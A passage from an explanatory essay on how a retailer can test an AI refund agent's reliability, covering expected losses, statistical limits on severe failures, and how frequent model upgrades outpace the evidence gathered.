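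An organisation can measure its own expectations more directly. Before the next test of the refund agent, each manager could write down how many of the day's 2,000 requests the agent will get wrong and how many severe failures it will cause in a year. If the managers expect about five errors a day and the test supports only an upper limit of 24, the retailer knows the size of the gap and what each manager expects. Repeating this after each upgrade would show whether expectations rise faster than the evidence improves.

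### Larger tasks and larger losses

Better agents tend to receive more work. Klarna, for example, first said its assistant did the work of 700 employees, then raised the figure to 853. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* says the reliability gap is widening as agents become more capable and organisations entrust them with more consequential actions. However, it measures benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how fast the assigned tasks are growing.

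Because expected loss also depends on volume and on the cost of each failure, growth in the work can outweigh a large fall in the failure rate:

| | Now | After the upgrade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Falls tenfold |
| Requests a day | 2,000 | 10,000 | Rises fivefold |
| Failures a day | 20 | 10 | Halves |
| Loss per failure | $15 | $150 | Rises tenfold |
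| Expected loss a day | $300 | $1,500 | Rises fivefold |

In this example, the agent's failure rate falls tenfold and it makes half as many errors, but those errors cost the retailer five times as much in total. To keep the loss at $300, the failure rate would have to fall fiftyfold.

The expansion can still be worthwhile despite the larger loss. If each request is also worth ten times as much to the retailer, the total value of the work rises fiftyfold and the loss per dollar of value falls tenfold. But keeping the old limits is dangerous, because the retailer set them for losses of $15 and $5,000. A manager who sees errors fall from 20 a day to 10 may think those limits are more than strict enough.

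The limit on severe failures becomes especially hard to support. Suppose a severe failure now costs $50,000 instead of $5,000, and the retailer wants the same expected loss of $100 a day from 10,000 daily requests. The limit tightens from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 5 million. Testing alone would require about 15 million clean requests to support the new limit. Even though the agent may well have improved fiftyfold, collecting them would take 1,498 days, or about four years, at the larger traffic, compared with 150 days for the original limit and traffic.

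### Evidence that arrives too late

Even the original 150 days is longer than many models stay current. GPT-5.5 came out 133 days after GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.7 came out 143 days after Opus 4.5, with other versions in between. A retailer that began collecting clean requests the day GPT-5.2 came out would still have needed more than two weeks to finish when GPT-5.5 came out. The Princeton researchers have the same difficulty. They had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, which was already available when they published their final results.

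Switching to a more reliable model can therefore lower demonstrated reliability. After 150 clean days, the evidence supports a severe failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000. If the retailer then switches to a new model, that evidence describes a system it no longer uses, and the first clean day with the new model supports a limit of only about 1 in 670. Yet the retailer usually expects more of the new model, having switched because it believed the model was better.

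Some of the old evidence still applies if the retailer has good reason to think the new version is no worse. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, 99% confidence in this reduced the extra testing to ten days, while 80% confidence left 96 days. Toloka's results make 99% hard to justify from a provider's announcement alone. They measure overall success on office tasks, not severe failures, but in all four comparisons success fell after an upgrade that buyers would have expected to help.

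If the provider allows it, the retailer could keep the old version and give up the improvement. Suppose the new model would halve ordinary errors and save $150 a day. That saving would disappear if severe failures rose from 1 in 100,000 requests to 2.5 in 100,000. To rule out that rate, the retailer would need about 120,000 requests without a severe failure, or 60 days of running the new model silently beside the old agent. A new model exactly at the severe-failure limit of 1 in 100,000 would have only about a 30% chance of getting through those 60 days without a severe failure, so the retailer might have to test for longer. Waiting 60 days would cost about $9,000 in lost savings, a little less than two wrong payments of $5,000.
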